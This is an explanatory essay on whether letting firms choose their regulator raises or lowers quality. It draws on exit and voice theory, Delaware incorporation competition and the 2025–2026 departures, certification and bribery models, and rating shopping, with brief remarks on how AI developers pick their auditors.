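# Choosing Your Own Regulator: Effects on Quality, and the Case of AI Auditing

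## Who chooses the regulator, who pays, and who is protected

Governments and private bodies check firms to protect people who cannot easily check for themselves. A diner cannot see the kitchen, and a depositor cannot read the bank's loan book. A regulator, in the broad sense, is any public or private body whose approval, inspection or audit a firm must obtain or submit to. The firm is the regulated party. The intended beneficiaries are the people the rules exist to protect, such as diners, depositors or the neighbours of a factory.

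The law assigns most firms their regulator. A US drug maker must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a US airline must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), however well or badly the agency works. Such a firm is a captive party. Other firms have a choice. A US bank can pick its supervisor by picking a federal or a state charter, a toaster manufacturer can take its product to any of several testing laboratories, and AI companies today largely pick the outside bodies that evaluate their models.

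Some defenders of free markets think that preventing firms from choosing their regulator does damage. In its strongest form, their claim is that such firms lose their incentive for quality. This combines two claims that need separate evidence, because either could be true while the other is false. The first is that an agency that cannot lose firms has little reason to do its job well. The second is that a firm stuck with such an agency has little reason to make safe products or deal honestly.

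### The regulator claim and the firm claim

The economist Howard Baetjer (2015) argues in *Regulating Regulators* that agencies that assure quality and safety are legal monopolies with a captive "client" base. A taxi company cannot reject the public service commission's standards and sign up with a rival standard-setter, and a drug maker cannot have some other body certify its drug. Firms may add stricter standards of their own, but they must still meet the agency's, and no rival can take over the agency's work if it does that work badly.

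The remaining check is political, and Baetjer thinks it is weak. He uses American public schools as an example. Teachers answer to principals, principals to school boards, boards to state education departments, departments to legislatures, and legislatures to voters. Each level knows less about the classroom than the level below. Voters have little reason to study how the school board has performed, because a single vote will almost certainly not decide the election. Baetjer concludes that the agencies are in practice unregulated.

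His argument explains why a monopoly regulator might go wrong. His cases are weaker evidence that the monopoly is the cause, because he mostly compares actual agencies with an imagined competitive system. One case also fits his thesis poorly. He blames the 2008 financial crisis partly on capital rules that let banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage securities. But US banks could choose among supervisors, and they faced a common set of rules whichever one they chose, so his complaint about banking is about uniform rules rather than a monopoly regulator.

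Baetjer does not make the firm claim, and some of his examples count against it. He notes that name-brand drug makers try to distinguish their products as better than generics, and that a taxi firm may enforce unusually high standards of punctuality. Both are captive parties that still compete on quality.

A closer precedent for the firm claim comes from Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. In "The Assault on Integrity", an essay he wrote in the 1960s as an associate of the novelist Ayn Rand, he argued that every businessman gains from a reputation for honest dealing and a good product. He also warned that the minimum standards in regulation "gradually tend to become the maximums as well". *Alan Greenspan, Meet Reality (Part II)* (Hurd, 2009) quotes both passages with approval. The two points connect if customers treat the official pass as proof enough, because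 a firm that does better than the pass mark then earns nothing extra for it and stops trying.

By 1997 Greenspan was making a more careful version of the argument. In a speech on derivatives, he said that government regulation may weaken regulation overall if it is ineffective or undermines the incentives for private checking (quoted in Economic Sociology & Political Economy, *Alan Greenspan's flaw, illusions and mumbling*, 2026). Plambeck and Taylor (2015) model a mechanism of this kind in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*. Firms have a reason to test their rivals' products, because evidence of a violation can get a rival's product blocked from sale. When the regulator does the testing, competitors test less, and firms may then make less effort to comply. In the model, leaving the testing to competitors, with the regulator only verifying their evidence, is the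 better choice in industries with a moderate number of firms, each with a strong brand and high quality.

These points concern the effects of regulation and how regulators act, and they apply whether or not the firm chose its regulator. For example, a minimum standard can become a maximum just as easily when five competing inspectors all certify to it.

Greenspan later gave up part of the premise. In October 2008 he told a congressional committee that he had been mistaken to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders, the Los Angeles Times reported in *What the oracle didn't see*. The admission weakens the idea that self-interest alone secures good conduct, though not conclusively, since the banks also operated under deposit insurance and government capital rules, and Hurd blames the standards that government had set.

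A captive firm has lost only one kind of pressure. Its customers can still go to a competitor, an injured person can still sue, and its insurer can still raise the premium. Anyone who argues that a firm does worse work because it cannot change its regulator has to show why those pressures fail or depend on the regulator.

### Three parties where a shop has two

Baetjer's example of good discipline is a supermarket selling red peppers. The same shopper picks the store, pays for the pepper and eats it. She can judge the pepper by squeezing it, and if it is soft she goes elsewhere next week.

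Regulation usually splits the roles of choosing the regulator, paying it, and being protected by it. Where firms can choose, they pick their regulator and often pay it, while the benefit is supposed to go to somebody else. Baetjer says the customers of private certifiers are the producers whose goods they certify. He thinks certifiers still serve the public's interest because consumers prefer goods with a trustworthy mark, so producers pay for the mark consumers trust, and a certifier whose mark becomes worthless loses its producers.

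The chain works only if consumers notice when a mark stops meaning anything, and if the people being protected are themselves consumers. Someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant may never buy its products, and would then have no purchases to withhold and no influence on which auditor the plant hires.

The FAA ran into the same confusion of roles, even though airlines could not choose their regulator. In a 2003 fact sheet on its customer service initiative, the FAA (2003) promised its "customers", meaning the businesses and people it regulated, considerate service, clear explanations and timely answers. In 2009 the agency's new head, Randy Babbitt, stopped calling airlines customers and called them "stakeholders" instead. Members of Congress and others had complained that the agency was putting the industry's economic interests above passengers' safety, according to AviationPros' *FAA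 Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'* (2009).

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. In regulation, exit means switching regulators while staying in the same business, so a bank that closes down has not exited in this sense. Voice means trying to improve a regulator by complaint, appeal, lobbying or public criticism.

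Hirschman assumed that exit generally took nothing from people unless loyalty held them back, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. He therefore warned that the easier it is to leave, the less likely people are to speak up, a relationship Wikipedia's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* compares to a seesaw. In one of his examples, Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile because critics caused less trouble abroad.

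The book's best-known commercial case is the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with them for freight. The shippers with most to complain about were the first to switch to lorries, so the railways lost their most persistent critics. They also lost revenue, but this did not frighten the managers because the railways had the backing of the public treasury. Exit can therefore discipline a regulator only if departures hurt it and enough parties who care about good work either stay and complain or leave because the work is poor.

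Hirschman later softened the warning. He came to think he had underrated voice, partly because the effort of speaking up can itself become a benefit to the speaker. In a 1993 article on the fall of East Germany, he accepted that exit and voice can strengthen each other, as emigration and street protest did there in 1989.

Customers who leave a shop or railway over poor quality want better quality, but a firm that leaves its regulator may want either a more competent one or a more lenient one. A lenient regulator approves or passes what should fail under the stated standard, and choosing a regulator because it is expected to be lenient is regulator shopping. Outsiders may not be able to tell which reason a firm had for leaving.

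The intended beneficiaries of regulation can usually influence a regulator only by speaking up. A depositor, for example, can move her money but cannot change her bank's supervisor. Firms that cannot switch regulators also depend on speaking up, and a regulator can make that easier. The FAA's 2003 initiative gave those it regulated a right to ask for review of any inspector's decision without fear of retribution, and the agency promised to publish the names and telephone numbers of people to contact. This helps a firm that has an unfair inspector, but it does not help passengers when an inspector is too friendly with an airline.

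### Who chooses and who pays

Who chooses a regulator and who pays for it are separate questions, though arguments about regulation often merge them. A tax-funded regulator is paid from general public revenue, so its income does not depend on the firms it oversees. A fee-funded regulator is paid by those firms, whether or not they can switch to another regulator. The table lists five common combinations.

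| Arrangement | Who chooses the regulator | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded agency | The law | Taxpayers | The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces |
| Fee-funded agency | The law | The regulated firms, through compulsory fees | The UK's Financial Conduct Authority |
| Choice among public agencies | The firm | Mostly the firm, through fees to the agency it picks | US banks choosing a national or a state charter |
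| Choice among private inspectors | The firm | The firm | A manufacturer sending an appliance to Underwriters Laboratories or a competing laboratory |
| Assigned inspector | A public authority | A common fund | Pollution auditors assigned to factories in a trial in Gujarat, India |

What a regulator can lose by angering a firm depends on who chooses the regulator and who pays it. A tax-funded agency loses no income. An agency funded by fees from firms that cannot switch regulators depends on its industry as a whole and may worry if the industry shrinks, but no single firm can take its fee elsewhere. When firms both choose and pay their regulator, it loses income each time one leaves, so a strict decision can cost it money. When inspectors are assigned to firms and paid from a common fund, they still earn fees, but the firms they inspect have no say in whether they earn the next one.

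Baetjer's argument deals only with who chooses the regulator. He treats the FDA as a monopoly, but fees from drug and device makers fund a large part of its budget. A critic who finds the agency too slow or too accommodating needs to work out whether the cause is its monopoly, its funding, or both.

Governments often use private inspectors to check whether firms meet the rules, an arrangement known as third-party verification. The legal scholar McAllister studied eight such programmes at six US federal agencies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, would extend a version of this arrangement to AI. Companies would have to choose a licensed private regulator but would be free to switch.

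### Three things people call quality

People who disagree about whether choice improves quality often mean different things by quality. Some mean the regulator's competence and speed, that is, whether its staff understand the business, answer promptly and treat similar cases alike. The Regulatory Review praises private kosher certifiers on these grounds, because they look for problems before customers are affected and revise their standards as they gain experience, while state officials wait for complaints and may take years to change a rule.

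Others mean strictness, which is how demanding the standard is and how firmly the regulator applies it. More strictness is not always better. In the free banking system imagined in FEE's *Government Regulators are Monopolies* (2016), a shorter version of Baetjer's case, associations of banks lose members when their standards are too strict or too loose. A strict rule may also be pointless. Leniency is a narrower fault, in which the regulator fails to apply its own standard, whether or not that standard is good.

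The third meaning of quality is the safety or honesty of what the firm itself does, such as whether a bank is sound, meat is clean, or an aircraft has been inspected. Only evidence on this kind of quality can test the claim that captive firms lose their incentive for quality. The other two kinds matter because they may affect this one.

The FAA's record includes results on service, strictness and conduct. On service, the agency gained nine points in the 2002 American Customer Satisfaction Index, the largest improvement of any government agency. On strictness, it ordered American Airlines in August 2008 to pay a $7.1 million penalty, among the largest it had ever assessed against an airline. On conduct, Southwest Airlines made nearly 60,000 flights in 2006 and 2007 on aircraft that had missed required examinations for structural cracks, including 1,451 after it had been told of the lapse.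 A better satisfaction score would not have revealed those flights.

In inspection data, an inspector's strictness is especially easy to confuse with the conduct of the firms it inspects. If 95% of firms pass one inspector and 80% pass another, the first inspector may be more lenient, or it may have better firms, perhaps because it helped them improve. Pass rates alone are not enough to determine which. The FAA's own audit, which Babbitt presented in 2009, found that airlines carried out 98% of the safety repairs and directives the agency ordered. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure comes from the regulator whose closeness to the airlines was in dispute.

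Better evidence comes from measurements that neither the firm nor its chosen regulator controls, such as a second inspector's reading at the same chimney or the number of banks that later fail. Even these measurements have limits. For example, serious aviation accidents are so rare that an airline can neglect its inspections for years without having one.

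## How the ability to leave can raise standards

The argument for letting firms switch regulators is that a regulator will improve to keep its firms if it lives on their fees or values the standing that comes from overseeing them. Slow answers, ignorant inspectors and pointless rules can drive firms to a rival, so the regulator hires people who understand the trade, decides cases faster and rewrites rules that suit nobody. Mitchell (2009), in *Regulatory Competition between States and Feds Should Be Expanded, not Curtailed*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that regulators are much more likely to behave responsibly when they know their "clients" have a choice.

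The theory behind this claim began with a question about towns.

### From towns to company law

In the 1950s the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson concluded that no market could find the right level of spending on goods that everyone shares, such as defence. A rational voter understates how much she wants them, hoping to enjoy them while others pay. Tiebout (1956) replied in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that local services are different because people can move. A family leaving the city compares the schools, beaches, policing and taxes of several suburbs and settles in the one that suits it best. The move reveals what the family wants, much as a purchase does.

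In Tiebout's model, people choose among towns whose taxes and services are fixed, so towns do not improve to attract residents. He adds only in a footnote that a city manager whose costs are higher than those of similar towns will soon be out of a job, and that residents can easily compare costs because towns publish them. Choice among regulators could work either way, by matching each firm to a regulator that suits it or by pushing every regulator to do better.

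The result depends on the strong assumptions that people move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and have no jobs tying them down, and that what one town does has no effect on its neighbours. Tiebout considered what happens when some of these fail. If lifeguards win a pay rise, taxes go up in every beach town, and a resident who never swims must decide whether the tax saved by moving to a town without a beach is worth the cost of the move. The more a move costs, the worse the match between people and towns. He also noted that a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. He thought some joining of local governments might be justified where such effects are large.

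American companies have a choice similar to that of Tiebout's families. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices and factories are, and that state's law and courts then govern relations between its managers and shareholders. The state is the regulator, the company the regulated party, and the shareholders the intended beneficiaries. Companies pay a yearly franchise tax to the state where they incorporate. Delaware, though small, has long attracted far more companies than any other state.

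In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that this arrangement harms shareholders. He said Delaware relied on revenue from charters, so it wrote its law to please corporate managers, often at shareholders' expense. Other states then had to offer equally attractive terms. Cary called the result a race to the bottom and wanted Congress to set national minimum standards.

The law professor Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would find shares unattractive if the company was chartered under a code unfavourable to shareholders. Romano (1998) explained in *Empowering Investors* that founders who choose a state that excuses fraud must sell their shares for less, just as a borrower likely to default must pay more interest. Founders therefore have a reason to choose a good legal regime. Small investors do not need to study the law themselves, because large institutions help set the price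 they pay. Those institutions held half of all US shares by 1995, up from less than a tenth in 1950.

Romano, a law professor at Yale, wanted to extend the arrangement to securities law, which governs what companies must tell investors and punishes fraud. Each company would choose between the rules of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and those of a state or a foreign country. Her best example of a monopolist's mistake is the SEC's ban on publishing earnings forecasts, which lasted for decades until 1979. Investors had a use for forecasts because a share's value depends on future earnings. She argued that with rival regimes, investors could have bid up the shares of companies free to publish forecasts, and the higher prices would have revealed the mistake.

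She based her argument on the evidence from company charters because she did not think economic theory alone settled the matter. In theory, a monopolist sets quality to suit the customer on the verge of leaving, so quality may be too high or too low, depending on how that customer differs from the average one.

### Choosing a strict regulator as proof of quality

Choice can also raise standards without any regulator changing what it does. For example, a maker of climbing ropes may know that its ropes are good when buyers cannot test them. It can choose between a laboratory that loads each sample until it breaks and one that mostly reads the paperwork. A maker of good ropes expects to pass the hard test, while a maker of weak ropes expects to fail it and waste the fee. Buyers can therefore infer something about the quality of the ropes from the maker's choice of laboratory. If they pay more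 for ropes tested by the strict one, makers of weaker ropes have a reason to improve.

If the law sent every maker to the same laboratory, buyers could not judge a maker by its choice of laboratory, and a maker far above the pass mark would look the same as one that barely passed. This is the most direct way a captive party loses a reward for good work, though the loss is partial because the maker can still buy a second, voluntary certificate, offer a guarantee or build a reputation.

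*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes when a tough certifier is worth having. In the model, the owner of an idea, such as a company promoting a technical standard, chooses among certifiers that differ in how far they side with owners or with users. The certifier studies the offering and endorses it or refuses, sometimes after demanding a lower price or a design change. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt or to pay.

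In the model, owners of more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users, who need less persuading. Owners of more doubtful offerings gain more from a tough endorsement. A strict certifier's approval therefore raises confidence in an offering, but choosing a strict certifier does not by itself identify the best firms. The model also gives some support to leaving the choice to owners. For mildly attractive offerings, regulation cannot improve on the owner's choice, and for attractive ones, partial regulation makes matters worse.

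Certifiers face a similar dilemma. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) showed, in a simple one-period version of their model, that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. Doing so builds trust in its endorsement, but may deter the technology owners who choose which certifier to apply to.

The signalling argument depends on buyers being able to tell a strict stamp from a lax one and caring about the difference. In an example with invented numbers, a strict stamp costs a firm 6 and a lax one costs 1. When buyers meet both conditions, the strict stamp earns the firm 12 and the lax one earns 4.

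| Situation | Gain from the strict stamp | Gain from the lax stamp | Firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can tell the stamps apart and bear the harm themselves | 12 − 6 = 6 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Strict |
| Buyers cannot tell the stamps apart | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Lax |
| Buyers can tell them apart, but the harm falls on outsiders | 5 − 6 = −1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Lax |

The 8 in the middle row is the average of 12 and 4, which is what buyers would pay if they guessed that half the stamps were strict. But once every firm has chosen the lax stamp and buyers have worked this out, they pay only 4, and each firm gains 3, half of what it gained when buyers could tell the stamps apart. No firm would gain by switching to the strict stamp alone, because the stamp would cost it 6 and buyers would still pay only 4.

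In the bottom row, buyers understand the stamps perfectly, so giving them better information would not help. They pay only 5 for the strict stamp because most of its benefit goes to other people, such as those living beside the factory. If those neighbours would gain 7, the strict stamp is still worth 12 in total and costs 6 to obtain, but no firm will buy it.

### What share prices show about Delaware

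Company law is a favourable place to test the argument that the ability to leave raises standards. Shareholders are the people the law protects, they can see which state a company has chosen, and the share price reflects what they think of that choice.

Romano counted six event studies of companies that changed their state of incorporation. An event study compares a share's return around some news with the return expected from the wider market's movements. Each found either a significant rise in share price or no significant change. Her own 1985 study found significant gains over three days, a week and a month.

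The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk objected that companies often move because they are planning something else, such as an acquisition, and that investors may be reacting to the plan. Romano's earlier comparison of companies with different accompanying plans weakens this objection, because it found no significant differences in their gains. Some of the other results are weaker evidence. One of the six studies, for example, found gains two years before the move, too early to be a clear reaction to the new law.

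Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, compared companies incorporated in Delaware with those incorporated elsewhere, instead of tracking companies that moved. He used Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies had a significantly higher Q, after he allowed for size, industry, profitability and other differences. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which usually offer shareholders a premium over the market price.

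The advantage did not last. In a working paper, *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, Subramanian (2002) estimated it at 2–3% for 1991–1996 and found no significant difference afterwards. In the version he published in 2004, he found that only small Delaware companies had ever been worth more. The larger ones, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no effect in any year from 1991 to 2002.

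He offered two explanations. Delaware's courts may have strengthened the right of a company's board to refuse a hostile bid, making the state's law more like that of other states. And as managers received more of their pay in shares, they had more to gain from a sale, so takeover law may have mattered less.

The fading of the Delaware premium is consistent with exit raising standards. If rival states copy a good law, the leader's advantage should disappear while shareholders everywhere are better off. A Delaware premium is also weak evidence that exit raises standards, since valuable companies may simply prefer Delaware. Comparing states at one moment cannot show whether competition raised or lowered the standard they all share.

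Other comparisons do not favour Delaware. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) found that incorporating outside the home state, including in Delaware, raised the return that investors demanded, though the researchers doubted that company law explained all of this. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar, 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada hurt share prices, although the state had sharply reduced the liability of directors and officers in 2001. One study Eldar cites found a higher Tobin's Q for firms incorporated in Nevada than for those in Delaware. Strict law can cost shareholders more than it saves them, so moving to a state with looser law does not necessarily leave them worse off.

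There is better support for the idea that a regulator's competence matters. Dammann (2017), in *Business Courts and Firm Performance*, compared companies that gained access to new specialist state courts for company disputes with companies that did not. Access was associated with a 5–7% rise in Tobin's Q, although the effect on accounting profits was significant only in some versions of the analysis. Delaware has long had such a court, the Court of Chancery. Texas has created a business court and Nevada has proposed one, both to compete with Delaware's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Reincorporation Trend Tied to Amended Code* (2025). This competition is improving something that both firms and shareholders value.

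Takeover law is the main evidence on Cary's side. In the 1980s most states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers' jobs and cost shareholders the premium that bidders pay. Romano accepted that these laws were a failure of state competition, but pointed out that Delaware was slow to pass one and that its version was milder. When Pennsylvania passed an especially harsh law, investors threatened to sell their shares, most companies there opted out of it, and other states did not copy it. But Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell reported in 2002 that states with more antitakeover laws did better at attracting incorporations, as one would expect if managers largely choose where to incorporate.

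### The departures from Delaware

The argument also depends on regulators caring about losing firms, and Delaware clearly does. Over the three decades before Romano wrote, franchise tax averaged 16.7% of the state's tax revenue, far more than Delaware spent on its company law and courts. Delaware charged more than other states and still led the market. Incorporation-related taxes and fees now bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of all state revenue, according to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware.

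Most other states have much less at stake. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that no state except Delaware stood to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from chartering firms, and that states largely did not compete for charters. Texas now competes openly, but money doesn't explain this well. Dell and ExxonMobil both decided this year to seek a move there, but they already paid Texas franchise tax because they operate in the state, as the law professor Ann Lipton explained in KSAT's *Companies moving their legal homes to Texas is good PR* (2026). Texas politicians talk more about the state's standing as a business centre than about revenue.

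In 2025 this rivalry led Delaware to pass a law called SB 21. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX had left, and critics objected to how Delaware treated controlling shareholders and to shareholders' rights to inspect company records. SB 21 narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder and limits shareholders' access to company records that they might use in a lawsuit, according to Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising ‘DExit’ Trend* (2026). The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

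Delaware had lost few companies when it passed SB 21. About 60 US public companies changed their state or country of incorporation between January 2024 and January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations*. Roughly half left Delaware, mostly for Nevada, and about 30% moved to Delaware. Coinbase still announced a move to Texas in November 2025, after SB 21, and complained of unpredictable outcomes in the Court of Chancery. *DExit Trends*, by the consultancy Analysis Group, lists twelve more completed moves out of Delaware in the first half of 2026, seven to Texas and five to Nevada. Lawyers disagree about whether SB 21 worked. Joshua Geffon, a corporate lawyer at Fenwick & West, told the Daily Journal that Delaware appeared to have stemmed the trend, while the law firm Foley & Lardner saw no material slowing through the first quarter of 2026. Delaware remains far ahead,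 with 62.5% of the 4,297 companies covered in *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, by the shareholder adviser ISS, against 5.3% in Nevada and 1.1% in Texas.

SB 21 shows that even a few departures can make a regulator act quickly, but the number of departures doesn't show whether the regulator got better. The law reduced what shareholders can do. If the old rules mainly encouraged wasteful lawsuits, this change helps shareholders as well as managers. But if they prevented controlling shareholders from enriching themselves at the expense of minority shareholders, it hurts the minority.

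Winter argued that founders who are about to sell shares get a lower price if they make a bad choice of state. These founders still favour Delaware. Geffon said that the venture capital community had largely stayed there, and *More on “DExit”* (2026) describes a dataset, compiled by the law professor Andrew Verstein, in which new incorporations in Delaware rose sharply in 2025.

Once a company has sold shares to the public, however, its founder may gain from a move that makes the company worth less. Suppose a founder still owns 40% of a company that sold its shares years ago, and moves it to a state where shareholders find it harder to sue. If the share price falls, the founder bears 40% of the loss and the other shareholders bear the rest, but only the founder benefits from the lighter scrutiny.

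A shareholder vote is meant to prevent this. Dell's shareholders approved its move to Texas with 97% of the vote, according to Revell's *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (2026). Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reports that investors had so far approved 11 of the 17 moves from Delaware to Texas proposed this season. These totals combine the votes of insiders and outside investors, so they are weak evidence of what outside investors want. A move can also bring in protections that shareholders have turned down. Archer's shareholders had declined to approve a clause shielding officers from some lawsuits, but Texas and Nevada law provide that shield by default, according to LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026).

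### What the argument needs

Exit raises standards most reliably when the people harmed by a bad regulator are the ones who choose it. For this reason, Romano left stockbrokers out of her own proposal. A brokerage's owners would choose its regulator, but the rules exist to protect its customers. She thought reputation would restrain the owners somewhat, but she did not trust it to make them choose what their customers would want. The same reasoning rules out most cases where the harm falls on strangers, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant.

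The people who pay for strictness must also be able to see it. Romano would have required companies to disclose their legal regime whenever they sold shares, and she relied on large institutions to understand what it meant. Few other markets have buyers with that much expertise. A shopper who sees two safety marks on a box usually doesn't know which laboratory was stricter.

Finally, switching has to cost a firm less than it gains. In the stamp example, when buyers can tell the stamps apart, a firm with the lax stamp gains 3 by changing to the strict one, so it will not switch if doing so costs more than 3. Lower switching costs then help the strict regulator. But when buyers cannot tell the stamps apart, a firm with the strict stamp gains 5 by changing to the lax one, and lower switching costs make that move easier too.

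## How the ability to leave can buy leniency

A firm that switches to a laxer regulator also puts pressure on the regulators that other firms have not left, because they can see that refusing a firm might mean losing it. Suppose a private inspector finds that a client's boiler fails the safety standard. If she refuses the certificate, the client can take its fee to an inspector across town who passes such boilers. She can keep the client by issuing the certificate, and neither of them has to mention a bribe or a threat for her to feel that pressure.

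### A condition for honest refusal

Her choice depends on five quantities. The client is worth c, the profit she expects from its fees now and in future. A refused client finds a laxer rival and leaves with probability e. A false approval comes to light, perhaps through an accident or a lawsuit, with probability d. If it does, she loses the rest of her business, worth V, and suffers any added penalty, L, such as a fine or the loss of her licence.

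If she refuses, she keeps the rest of her business and has a chance of 1 − e of keeping the client, so she can expect V + (1 − e)c. If she passes the boiler, she keeps the client but risks V and L, so she can expect c + V − d(V + L). Refusing is at least as good for her when

d(V + L) ≥ e × c

The left side is the expected cost of a false approval, and the right side is the expected cost of an honest refusal. The table shows both for a client worth 10, other business worth 40 and a one-in-ten chance of exposure. These numbers are only illustrative.

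| Situation | e | L | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of a false approval | Better choice for the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client cannot leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Refuse |
| Laxer rivals are hard to find | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Refuse |
| Laxer rivals are easy to find | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | Approve |
| Laxer rivals are easy to find, with a penalty | 0.8 | 50 | 8 | 9 | Refuse |

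Without a penalty, the inspector is honest as long as e is no higher than 0.4, and a penalty of 50 raises that limit to 0.9. If every refused client were certain to leave, only a penalty of 60 or more would keep her honest. In these calculations she keeps the client's fees even after exposure. If she lost those too, the threshold of 4 would rise only to 5.

The inspector also risks losing a client worth 10 when she refuses a sound boiler by mistake, which is how exit corrects an ignorant or high-handed regulator. But the same risk also pushes her to approve unsound boilers, which does harm. Only the risk of exposure makes her treat sound and unsound boilers differently.

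If clients cannot leave, e is 0 and a refusal costs her nothing. A tax-funded regulator is in the same position because c is 0. That removes one reason for leniency, but she may still pass a bad boiler to avoid an argument, or because its owner has influence over her budget. She also loses nothing by refusing a good boiler.

### Where the laxer rival comes from

The chance that a refused client finds a laxer rival depends on how other regulators behave. An inspector who has just opened for business has no other clients to lose, so her V is 0. Unless the law adds a penalty, she gains by passing a bad boiler, however small e is.

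One such newcomer can make a pass easy to find across the whole town. If e rises from 0.3 to 0.8, previously honest inspectors expect to lose 8 by refusing a pass and only 4 by granting one. This gives them a reason to turn lenient too, which raises e further. An inspector who keeps refusing loses clients, and each loss reduces V. Losing one client worth 10 lowers her threshold from 4 to 3.

A newcomer might instead try to build a good name. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, surveyed research on credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. In their own model, included in the survey, a new agency must reach a certain reputation within a limited time to survive. Investors then cannot rely on it to rate truthfully, because it badly needs its ratings to look right. However, the survey also reports that when Standard & Poor's began rating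 insurers, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best, which had been the only agency in that market.

A lax rival attracts refused clients only if its approval is worth having. In the earlier example of the two stamps, the strict stamp was worth 3 more to a firm than the lax one when buyers could tell them apart. A firm that was refused the strict stamp would therefore do better to fix the fault and reapply if the repair cost less than 3. The firm has no such reason to stay when buyers cannot tell the stamps apart, or when the law requires only a certificate from any licensed body.

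### Why one certifier can be more trustworthy than several

Dividing a market among more regulators gives refused clients more places to go and leaves each regulator with less to lose. Suppose a town has 20 boilers, each worth 10 in fees, and the chance of exposure is still one in ten. A single inspector with all 20 clients risks the 190 in fees from her other clients when she passes a bad boiler, an expected loss of 19. That is more than the client's fee of 10, so she would be honest even if the client were certain to leave. If five inspectors have four clients each, the fees at risk (V) are only 30 and the expected loss is 3, so they are honest only while the chance that a refused client leaves (e) is 0.3 or less. In markets with few clients, such as the auditing of frontier AI developers, V is small even for a single regulator.

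Strausz (2004) built a full model of this effect in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*. In each period a new producer arrives with one item to sell. The item's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay exactly that amount. Only the producer knows it before the sale, so without certification buyers pay the average, 1/2, for every item.

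A certifier can measure an item's quality and announce it for a price p. Producers buy the certificate if their item's quality is above 2p. Uncertified items are then worth p on average, so a producer whose item has quality 2p gets p whether or not they certify it, once the fee is subtracted.

The certifier can also cheat by offering to certify a poor item at the top quality of 1. A producer who would otherwise get p will pay up to 1 − p for the false certificate. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the item, and after one false certificate they never trust that certifier again.

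Strausz proved that the certifier stays honest only if its profit from all future honest work is worth at least as much to it as this bribe. This is the honesty condition when exposure is certain (d = 1), there is no added penalty, and the bribe replaces e × c.

In the simplest case, measuring costs nothing and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe. Its most profitable price is 1/4. Half the producers buy at that price, so it earns 1/8 per period on average, while the largest bribe is 3/4. To resist that bribe, it must value its future at six or more periods of profit. If two certifiers split the market equally at the same price, each would earn half as much, so each would have to value its future at twelve or more periods of its own profit.

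Certifiers with fewer customers must therefore earn more from each one to stay honest. Strausz concluded that a single certifier can offer honest certificates at a lower price than several can. When certifiers competed on price in his model, one won the whole market, but the competition kept its price at the lowest level at which buyers could still trust it.

The same logic explains why producers pay an outside certifier instead of vouching for themselves. The certifier gains future business from many producers by being honest, but it can sell a false certificate to only one at a time.

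His result depends on buyers always finding out and never forgiving. His model shows that dividing the market reduces what a certifier has to lose. Because each producer uses at most one certifier, the model does not measure the extra damage when a refused client can try a laxer rival.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had falsely certified the accounts of the energy company Enron. The act separated auditing from consulting so that clients could not reward auditors with consulting contracts for favourable audits. Strausz pointed out that it also reduced the future income an honest auditor could expect, and so might weaken honesty. In the honesty condition, consulting work for the audited client is part of c, while consulting work for everyone else is part of V. A ban therefore helps if one client supplies most of the consulting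 income, but may do harm if many clients each supply a little.

In a later model, Pollrich and Wagner found that a certifier can also reduce the temptation by disclosing less precise results, which limits the bribes it can be offered (*Informational opacity and honest certification*). For example, a false pass mark usually raises the price of a poor item by less than a false top score does.

### Shopping among honest agencies

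A market can produce lenient results even if every regulator in it is honest. Regulators make mistakes, and a firm that can consult several of them and publish only the answer it likes will benefit from the mistakes in its favour.

For years, bond issuers could shop around for credit ratings. According to testimony that Jeon and Lovo quote, a rating agency charged one fee to tell an issuer its likely rating and another to publish it. An issuer that disliked the likely rating could choose not to have it published, and investors never learned that it had asked. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

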